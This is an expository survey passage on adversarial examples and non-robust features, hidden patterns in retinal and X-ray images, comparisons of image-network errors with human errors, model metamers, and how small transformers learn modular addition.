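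Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". A tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well, and the allowed changes are "small" only by a measure that people chose. Suppose that cats average 1 and dogs −1 on measurement A, with a typical spread of 1, and that they average 0.1 and −0.1 on measurement B, with a typical spread of 0.05. If the variation is bell-shaped, the sign of A identifies the animal correctly about 84% of the time and the sign of B about 98%, so a network gains accuracy by relying on B. But lowering B by 0.2 gives a typical cat the B value of a typical dog, while lowering A by 0.2 makes little difference. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, the vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the measure used to limit the attacker's changes and the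 scale on which the data vary.

If they are right, explanations such as relevance maps are also limited. As long as a model depends on patterns that mean nothing to people, any explanation that makes sense to them will leave out part of what the model uses.

### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the claims and published six comments in August 2019. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, two of those who reran the relabelling experiment, had been sceptical at first.

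Goh suspected that the alterations might add a faint trace of visible, robust features of the new class. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a simple classifier on the randomly relabelled pictures, giving it access only to provably robust features. It got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, so part of the random-label result has a less surprising explanation. When the new labels followed the fixed rule, the same classifier got 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so leaked robust features don't explain that result.

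In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran made adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He altered each picture to mislead one network while keeping ten others correct. These examples misled the target network 99.3% of the time, about as often as standard ones, but they misled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for standard ones. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to choose the wrong labels. A network trained on the standard examples classified 33.2% of ordinary pictures correctly. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.8% correctly, and 70.8% of its answers followed the wrong labels, as one would expect if it had learned the visible shapes.

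Nakkiran's figures for the standard examples also show that the original effect is mixed. In one test, 33.2% of answers were right and 27.3% followed the wrong labels. With a different limit on the changes, 23.7% were right and 40.4% followed the wrong labels, so in that case the visible shapes had more influence than the faint patterns. Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because under it every dataset has such features.

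In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that some do, so fixing the bugs in a network will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They give a similar answer to Eric Wallace, who found that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes, or from its labels for unrelated pictures. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on such labels will learn the association and do better than chance on real frogs. This explains the result well, but anyone can see a green background, and relying on it is an ordinary shortcut. In this debate, "useful" means only that a pattern predicts the label in the given dataset.

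Later work has kept the distinction between bugs and features but disagreed about how adversarial examples arise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes samples that use non-robust features from those that do not. In superposition, a network stores more internal features than it has room for, so they overlap and interfere. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they are easy to reverse and interfere heavily with others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the enormous variety of pictures that a network will classify as, say, a panda. That set extends in so many directions that an attacker can easily find a member of it close to any photograph. These explanations concern the inside of the network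 more than the photographs, but they can be true alongside the relabelling result, which shows that useful faint patterns exist but not how many adversarial examples depend on them.

### Can people see the patterns after all?

Some adversarial pictures may make more sense to people than they first appear to. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 computer-generated patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. For each pattern, people were asked which of two labels the machine had chosen. One was the network's label, and the other was the label of another picture in the set, picked at random. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

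A reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) makes this agreement look much weaker. When Zhou and Firestone offered all 48 labels at once, people matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, where guessing would give 2%, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Dujmović and colleagues also ran a new test with closer alternatives. The network had classified one picture, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano, and participants had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was only 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%, although the network was more than 99% confident with a thousand labels to choose from. People seem to have used rough cues such as colour to rule out implausible answers.

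The patterns in most of these tests were also visible, unlike the speckle on the panda. In the one test with slightly altered handwritten digits, average agreement was 16%, compared with 11% for guessing. So there is only weak evidence that people respond to imperceptible changes as the network does.

### Patterns that come from the camera or the calculation

A pattern can predict the label without belonging to the thing in the picture. Buckner points out that the debate had treated every pattern as either signal or noise. He adds a third category, the artefact, which recording or processing creates but which may still be informative. A lens flare shows where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. Engineers sometimes approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, and the sum overshoots where the signal jumps suddenly. The overshoot reliably marks the place of the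 jump but gives the wrong height. Buckner also describes his own visual migraines. When he lived in Germany, he had them only while cycling through one forest on sunny days, so the shimmering shape in his vision predicted the forest perfectly without being part of it.

A pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people, and those contrasts matter in mating. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on purpose. A director who deliberately adds lens flares to a film would not call them artefacts. Similarly, a quirk of the cameras may be good evidence for a program that only has to sort photographs from the same source, but it would be useless for learning about dogs.

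Buckner leaves open which non-robust features are artefacts. He suggests, among other tests, checking whether a pattern turns up under many different methods. Non-robust features transfer between networks of different designs, which counts in their favour, but those networks learn from the same photographs in much the same way. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), work from 2023 argued that non-robust features are useful only when networks train on labels, which counts against them. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and traces the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. These features are useful on average, but they can mislead a network even when no attacker has altered the picture.

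People usually say that an adversarial example "fooled" the network. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such networks to a Potemkin village, a facade with nothing behind it. "Fooled" is fair when an attacker has reversed a pattern that normally predicts the label, because the network relied on evidence that usually works and somebody faked it. The word does not mean that the network saw a gibbon where people saw a panda. A person could not have used the pattern, but that alone does not make it bad evidence. In Nakkiran's examples there was no such evidence to fake, and the network simply made an error.

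### Sex from the retina and race from an X-ray

Medical images are better for testing whether a hidden pattern is real, because researchers can compare the pattern with the body. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 on two separate groups of patients. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen man higher than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 0.5. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

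Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find out what the networks were using. Eye doctors who did not know which prediction each map belonged to found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that reached 0.97, so they are only a hint of what the more accurate networks used.

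Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). Their model was right for 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data and 78.6% of those from elsewhere. The most important region was the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, rather than the optic disc.

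Other researchers measured the eyes directly. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group on young adults, in which women's photographs had stronger green and blue, a more oval optic disc and an artery that ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model using such measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. People can therefore measure part of the pattern, but the rest is still unexplained. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

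X-rays have proved harder. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves, which radiologists generally believe nobody can tell from an X-ray. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the pictures came from a hospital system that the network had not trained on. The researchers then tested one explanation after another:

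- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65.
- Hiding the brightest parts of the picture, which include bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.
- One ninth of the picture was usually almost as good as the whole.
- Networks still did well on pictures filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays.

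They could not isolate a cause, but argued that the networks did not depend on local differences in how hospitals take pictures. Later work casts doubt on that. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the information lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, they found that a count of how many pixels have each shade is enough to predict race, with no information about where the pixels are. Sutariya and Petersen also cite *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which found that technical settings such as the patient's position relative to the machine contribute a good deal. *RadDiff* (2026) compared the X-rays that a network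 had most confidently sorted by race and concluded that the predictions depended largely on non-biological differences. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still predict race from heart scans after the researchers had removed the heart from the picture, and that the networks responded most to fat under the skin and to flaws in the image.

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when it makes a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that existing diagnostic models appear to use race, because those models work less well for some groups. Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained only a final layer to predict race from the network's internal state. The AUC was 0.64 on pictures from the same source and 0.62 on pictures from elsewhere, far below the figures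 for networks trained only to predict race. They also cite work that found no more trace of race in diagnostic networks than in one trained on everyday photographs.

These networks "understand" only in the sense that they succeed reliably. The retinal network can sort eyes by sex better than any eye doctor, but it does not explain why the eyes differ. Researchers had to find that explanation by measuring optic discs and arteries. Still, dismissing the ability because no doctor has it would be an anthropocentric mistake.

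### Telling a shortcut, an artefact and a discovery apart

A hidden pattern counts as a discovery if it is a feature of the thing pictured and experts did not know about it. Shortcuts and artefacts can overlap. For example, a quirk of one hospital's machine is both. These four checks separate the possibilities, but each can mislead when used alone.

1. **Try new data sources.** Test the model on pictures from other places, machines and groups of people. A shortcut that depends on one collection will fail, and a drop like the one that Korot and colleagues found suggests that part of the score was local. But the X-ray networks passed this check, and hospitals may share the same habits of positioning and exposure.
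2. **Remove the suspected pattern.** Cover it, crop it out or filter it, and see whether the score falls. With the heart scans, this showed that most of the information about race lay outside the heart. If the information is spread over the whole picture, as it is in chest X-rays, removing any one patch will change little.
3. **Retrain.** Editing a picture shows what an existing model depends on, and training a new model on edited pictures shows what information is left. Sutariya and Petersen found that cropping X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC for race on outside pictures from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly changed the diagnoses, but made no difference on pictures from the original source. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.57 and made the diagnoses worse. *RoentMod* adds realistic signs of disease to X-rays. It showed that diagnostic models were using signs of one disease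 as a shortcut to another, and that training on the edited pictures removed the shortcut.
4. **Search for the cause.** Find something measurable that could produce the pattern, and change it if possible. Buckner's migraine fails this check, because medicine would stop the migraine without changing the forest. If a pattern responds to the settings of the machine, it is an artefact. If it follows from anatomy, and new methods and new patients confirm it, it is a discovery.

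By these checks, the retinal pattern is at least partly a discovery, because researchers have measured some of the differences in the eye. The X-ray pattern looks mostly like an artefact of how hospitals take the pictures, although differences in the body, such as the fat in the heart scans, may explain part of it.

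## Comparing image models with people, error by error

The two horse classifiers scored within about a point of each other, although one relied on a copyright tag. A network that scores as well as a person may likewise be using a different method. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares this with quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result, so nobody can tell from the output which one ran.

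Errors reveal more than accuracy does. If a network and a person recognise objects in the same way, they should get the same pictures wrong, so if their errors are unrelated, their methods differ. Similar errors do not show that the methods are the same, because different methods can fail on the same pictures. People and ordinary classifiers both get about 96% of clear photographs right when they choose among sixteen broad categories. That leaves few errors to compare, so researchers alter the pictures to make them harder.

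### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what happens when an object's shape and texture point to different answers. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters, were then the standard design for image classifiers. The researchers used a program to redraw photographs of objects with the surface of something else, producing 1,280 pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Participants saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then chose one of sixteen categories. The researchers told them there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

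ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled the cat an Indian elephant. The table gives the share of answers that matched each cue across all the pictures, leaving out the many that matched neither.

| Who answered | Went by shape | Went by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

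Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet, the collection on which these networks trained. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network whose units each received a patch of at most 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these pictures. It gave shape answers 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures. The same design can therefore rely on either cue, depending largely on the training pictures.

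Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the original experiment biased its result. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which increased the amount of texture in the image. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have led them to choose by shape when they were unsure. A network can also follow one cue over another because it is more conspicuous, even if the network hardly needs that cue for ordinary photographs.

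Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall outline. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. To weaken texture, they smoothed away surface detail but kept the main edges, and to remove colour they made the pictures grey. Twenty people took the same test with word buttons instead of silhouettes. The figures are shares of the accuracy each had on the original pictures:

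| Who answered | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

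The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when the parts of objects were broken up, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But their title claims more than their results support. Smoothing away texture reduced the basic network's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth, so the network depended on texture much more than people do. The gap is far smaller in the newer networks, and CLIP nearly matches people in every condition. The researchers mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with great confidence, which may inflate the networks' scores, and the shuffling resembles some of the alterations already used in modern training.

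Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found problems in the scoring too. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at using both. The scoring also ignores guesses outside a short list of labels, so a network whose first guess is "rabbit" and second is "cat" can count as having answered "cat". With all labels allowed, CNNs named the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%.

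Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures, each showing a clean shape or a clean texture, and scored networks by how high the right label ranked among all their guesses. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict pictures. The new pictures don't set shape against texture, so this test measures which cues a network can use, while the original measured which cue it follows when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the textures in the original pictures. Their answers often differed, with an agreement score of 0.29 where 1 is perfect, so people may have gone by shape in the original test partly because they could not make out the texture.

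### Counting shared mistakes

Error consistency needs no theory about which cues matter. Researchers show the same pictures to a person and a network, and count how often both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance. If the two have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Kappa, a measure that social scientists had long used to compare raters, gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

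kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a person gets 90. By chance, they would be expected to agree, meaning both right or both wrong, on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the pictures. If they agree on 80 pictures, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. They are both wrong on five pictures, compared with the two expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they were right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

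Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann calculated kappa for the cue-conflict pictures, counting the shape as the right answer. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50 paired with a person had 0.068, and AlexNet, from 2012, was slightly higher at 0.080. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops that its designers built to resemble the visual system of primates. Its kappa was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The highest kappa between any two networks in their tests, 0.793 on line drawings, was between two with quite different designs. The networks' errors overlapped with one another's much more than people's did, but overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict.

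*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, and more training data helped more than better design. The networks still made different errors from people, though kappa often rose for those trained on ten to a thousand times as many pictures. In *LAION-C* (2025), a collection of altered pictures for models trained on web-scale data, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. These pictures differ from those used in 2020, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but even a kappa of 0.45 means that models and people do not share most of their errors.

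Kappa is also noisier than these figures suggest. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) calculated how much it would vary across fresh samples of answers. Even with 400 pictures, the plausible range can be 0.2 wide. The difference between people and machines remains after accounting for this uncertainty, but many of the published differences between models do not. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures, difficult enough that people get about three quarters right.

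A second problem, they point out, is that kappa cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ. In the example above, even if all ten of the person's mistakes had been among the network's twenty, the two would have agreed on 90 pictures and kappa would have been only 0.62. Two people usually have similar accuracies and a person and a network often do not, so some of the gap in kappa reflects a difference in skill, not in method.

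Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted altered pictures by how hard people found them. Grouping them by the strength of the alteration would mix easy pictures with impossible ones, because a given amount of blur may matter little while the same amount of noise makes a picture very hard to recognize. In 11 of 65 conditions people did no better than guessing, so there was no human pattern for a network to match. In the remaining conditions, models that learn from pictures together with text were the most consistently similar to people, but none came near the agreement between two people.

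The comparison also depends on what counts as the same mistake. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), models that take both pictures and text were tested on finding spatial inconsistencies in scenes. The models got wrong most of the items that people got wrong, which error consistency would record as agreement, but people and models rarely gave the same wrong answer. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that most differences between models' and people's descriptions of everyday scenes have shrunk over a decade of models. The one kind of error that remains significant suggests that the newer models sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

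### Pictures that are identical to a network

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the receptors in the eye. Psychologists call such pairs metamers: stimuli that differ physically but that a person cannot distinguish. They show what a visual system throws away. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks:

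1. Feed a photograph, say of a dog, into a trained network and record the internal state at one stage.
2. Start a second picture as random noise and record its internal state at the same stage.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second picture, a little at a time, to reduce the difference between the two states. The weights stay fixed.
4. Stop when the states are nearly identical and the network gives both pictures the same label.
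5. Show the second picture to people and ask them to choose among sixteen categories.

Most networks of this kind process a picture in one direction, so if two pictures produce the same state at one stage, the difference between them is lost and every later state is the same too. Losing some differences is useful, since a network must discard details such as lighting to recognise a dog in both sun and shade. If a network discarded only what people discard, people would still recognise the dog in any other picture that produced the same state.

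People recognised the metamers from early stages well, but for the last stages they did little better than guessing. Many of these pictures looked like plain noise. This was true of ten standard networks, including some trained on very large collections. Metamers from networks that learned without labels were no easier to recognise, and neither were those from the ResNet-50 that had learned to rely on shape from repainted pictures. Feather and colleagues found the same with spoken words, where metamers from late stages sounded like noise to people.

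Late-stage metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, because the change is obvious to people but makes no difference to the network. Adversarial training makes them easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. One had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, and the other smoothed its signals before discarding some of them. People recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often, so resistance to attack alone doesn't explain how recognisable metamers are.

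It is debatable how much this matters for ordinary photographs. Training rewards only the right label on photographs, so it puts little constraint on how a network responds to patterns that look like noise, which a camera is unlikely to produce. But if a network had learned what a dog looks like in the way a person does, noise could not exactly reproduce its internal state for "dog". Feather and colleagues could also have set a stricter test, since people only had to put the two pictures in the same category, not find them indistinguishable. The reverse test isn't possible, because nobody can record a person's internal state in enough detail to make a human metamer for the late stages of vision and check how a network labels it.

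Later work suggests that the strangeness is partly specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks generally could not either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes pictures made to match the internal states of several networks at once. Some of these looked natural, while late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable. The search method also makes a difference. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes another way of finding pictures that leave a network's response unchanged. For late stages, other networks could identify these pictures much more easily than metamers, but this is weaker evidence about people.

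### Similar maps, different routes

Researchers can also compare a network's internal states with human judgements. They ask people how alike pairs of pictures are, measure the distance between the network's internal states for the same pairs, and check whether the two correlate. Neuroscientists do something similar with recordings from animals' brains. Networks do well on such measures, and Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, reports that some researchers consider these networks the most promising artificial models of how primates judge similarity. Work by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, cited by Burgert and colleagues, suggests that the kind of training matters more than the size of the network.

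CORnet-S had the leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes predicting the activity of neurons, yet its errors were no more like people's than ResNet-50's were. Three of the networks in Feather and colleagues' first experiment ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of this kind, yet people could not recognise the metamers made from their late layers. One explanation for these mismatches is that similarity tests use natural pictures. On such pictures, two systems can both place dogs near wolves and far from lorries, and so produce similar maps, while relying on different input features.

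Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious claim in 2024, that capable models are all approaching the same way of representing the world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Using captioned pictures, they measured how much each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for better language models, although the vision and language models had trained on different data. Huh and colleagues argue that few representations work for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves a model fewer options, and that the remaining ones reflect the world that produced the data.

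But the overlap was small, at most about 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. They also raised two objections to their own view: a picture and a sentence do not carry the same information, and developers copy one another's designs, which would make models alike whatever the world is like. The error-consistency results partly support this concern. In 2020 the networks' errors were much like one another's but hardly like people's, so agreement among models is not evidence that they are approaching the human way of seeing or the truth. The joint metamers are better evidence for Huh and colleagues' view, because what several networks had in common was closer to what people recognise than what any one network did alone.

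### Making the comparison fair

In a 2020 paper on competence and performance, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a difference in scores may come from the conditions of a test. He suggested three remedies: put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The experiments above use the second. Most networks process a picture in a single pass, so Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of noise, to keep them from going over it a second time. Their finding that the best networks match or beat people therefore applies to people who get only a glimpse. Another group tested people who had longer to look and reported the result in *Humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, given enough time*.

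*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a case in which the choice of pictures strongly affected the result. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. They measured the "recognition gap", which is the drop in the recognition rate at the last step, so a fall from 90% to 20% is a gap of 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines, and the researchers concluded that human vision used features that the machines lacked. But they had chosen the crops by where people failed. When another team chose the crops by where a network failed, the network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one.

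Buckner traces many unfair comparisons to "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. It combines anthropocentric bias with too much trust in introspection and tradition as guides to how well people think. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he gives examples from research on apes. Experimenters have tested children on a carer's lap and chimpanzees through a plastic screen with strangers, then attributed the difference in scores to intelligence.

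Buckner applies this to the complaint that networks need millions of examples while a child learns from one. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve separate images a second, so a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, from many angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner thinks tens of thousands of training examples would be a fair count. That estimate is rough, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical and teach less than the same number of different photographs, but it is more accurate than counting the whole experience as one example.

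Buckner also objects that a standard classifier has to choose a label from its list, while a person can say that something looks like a bagel but is not one. Most of the tests described here avoid that difference by giving people the same sixteen categories. Error consistency also avoids an inflated picture of human performance, because it compares networks with what people actually did. The benchmark is the kappa of 0.331 between two people, who often disagree about which pictures are hard, rather than a perfect score of 1. Networks fell far short of it in 2020, and newer models that learn from pictures and text are closer but have not reached it. "Human-level" fairly describes how often the best classifiers are right, as long as the people had only a glimpse, but not how the classifiers reach their answers.

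## How neural networks learned to add

Comparing errors can show that a network and a person use different methods, but not what the network's method is. For a few simple tasks, researchers have worked out the method from the network's weights and internal states. Addition is one of the best studied. It is a good test case because most people learned the same method at school and a sum is either right or wrong.

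### A network that memorised first and generalised later

The clearest results come from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Similarly, the sum of two numbers modulo 7 is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. Each network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4 or that either is a quantity, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the cells it trained on. The researchers kept the other cells for testing.

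Power and colleagues' best-known example is a division table, with half of the cells used for training. Within 1,000 steps the network got almost every training cell right, but it did no better than chance on the test cells. Its test accuracy hardly improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to come close to perfect. The researchers named this late improvement "grokking", after a slang word for understanding something thoroughly. It did not happen on every task. On one complicated formula, the network only memorised the training cells, even when they made up 95% of the table.

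### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does once it has generalised. Their main network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It ended up with this method:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets the speed of rotation. With k = 1, counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle once, and with k = 3 it goes round three times. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
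2. Add the two angles. Because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and a similar rule holds for the sine, multiplying and adding the stored values is enough.
3. Compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c. The cosine of the difference is 1 when the two angles match, and lower otherwise.
4. Do this at several speeds at once, add up the cosines for each c, and choose the answer with the highest total.

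With p for the number at which the count starts again, the whole method fits in one formula:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The method needs no separate step for the wrap-around, since a full turn brings the angle back to where it started. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, with speeds 1 and 3, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
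| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

At speed 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Those two score poorly at speed 3, where 0 and 4 come closest instead. Only the correct answer scores well at both speeds, and its combined score is 1.60 higher than the next best.

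The extra speeds matter more with larger numbers. Modulo 113, any single speed gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's score. The network used five speeds: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An ordinary clock has two hands for a similar reason. The hour hand alone determines the time but is hard to read precisely, while the minute hand is easy to read but repeats every hour.

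### Testing the recovered method

Nanda and colleagues first examined the numbers the network stored for its 113 symbols. These could have had any arrangement, but they followed waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The same five frequencies appeared in the neurons, the units in the network's middle layer, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a single frequency.

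Patterns like these could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers tested them by deleting parts of what the network computes. Deleting any one of the five speeds from the network's output scores made the error much larger. Deleting everything except the five lowered the error by 70%, so the rest had been adding a little error. Finally, they removed from the neurons' output only the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines. The error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

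Once they knew the five speeds, the researchers could trace how the method had developed. They tracked the error with only those speeds kept and, separately, the error on the training pairs with those speeds removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about 9,400 passes, the angle method grew, although the ordinary scores barely changed. In the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

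Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, drove the change. It favours the angle method, which needs less total weight than a list of memorised answers. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not generalise without weight decay or a similar pressure, though the division network in the earlier study generalised without weight decay after far more steps.

The network changed gradually and only its score rose suddenly, although the word "grokking" suggests a flash of insight. An examiner who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though most of the general method was already in place. This is competence without performance, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

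### Other networks, other methods

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found that other networks learned a different one, which they called the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Which method a network learns depends on its design and training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract procedure behind the variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned modular addition on pictures of numbers and also represented the numbers with periodic features.

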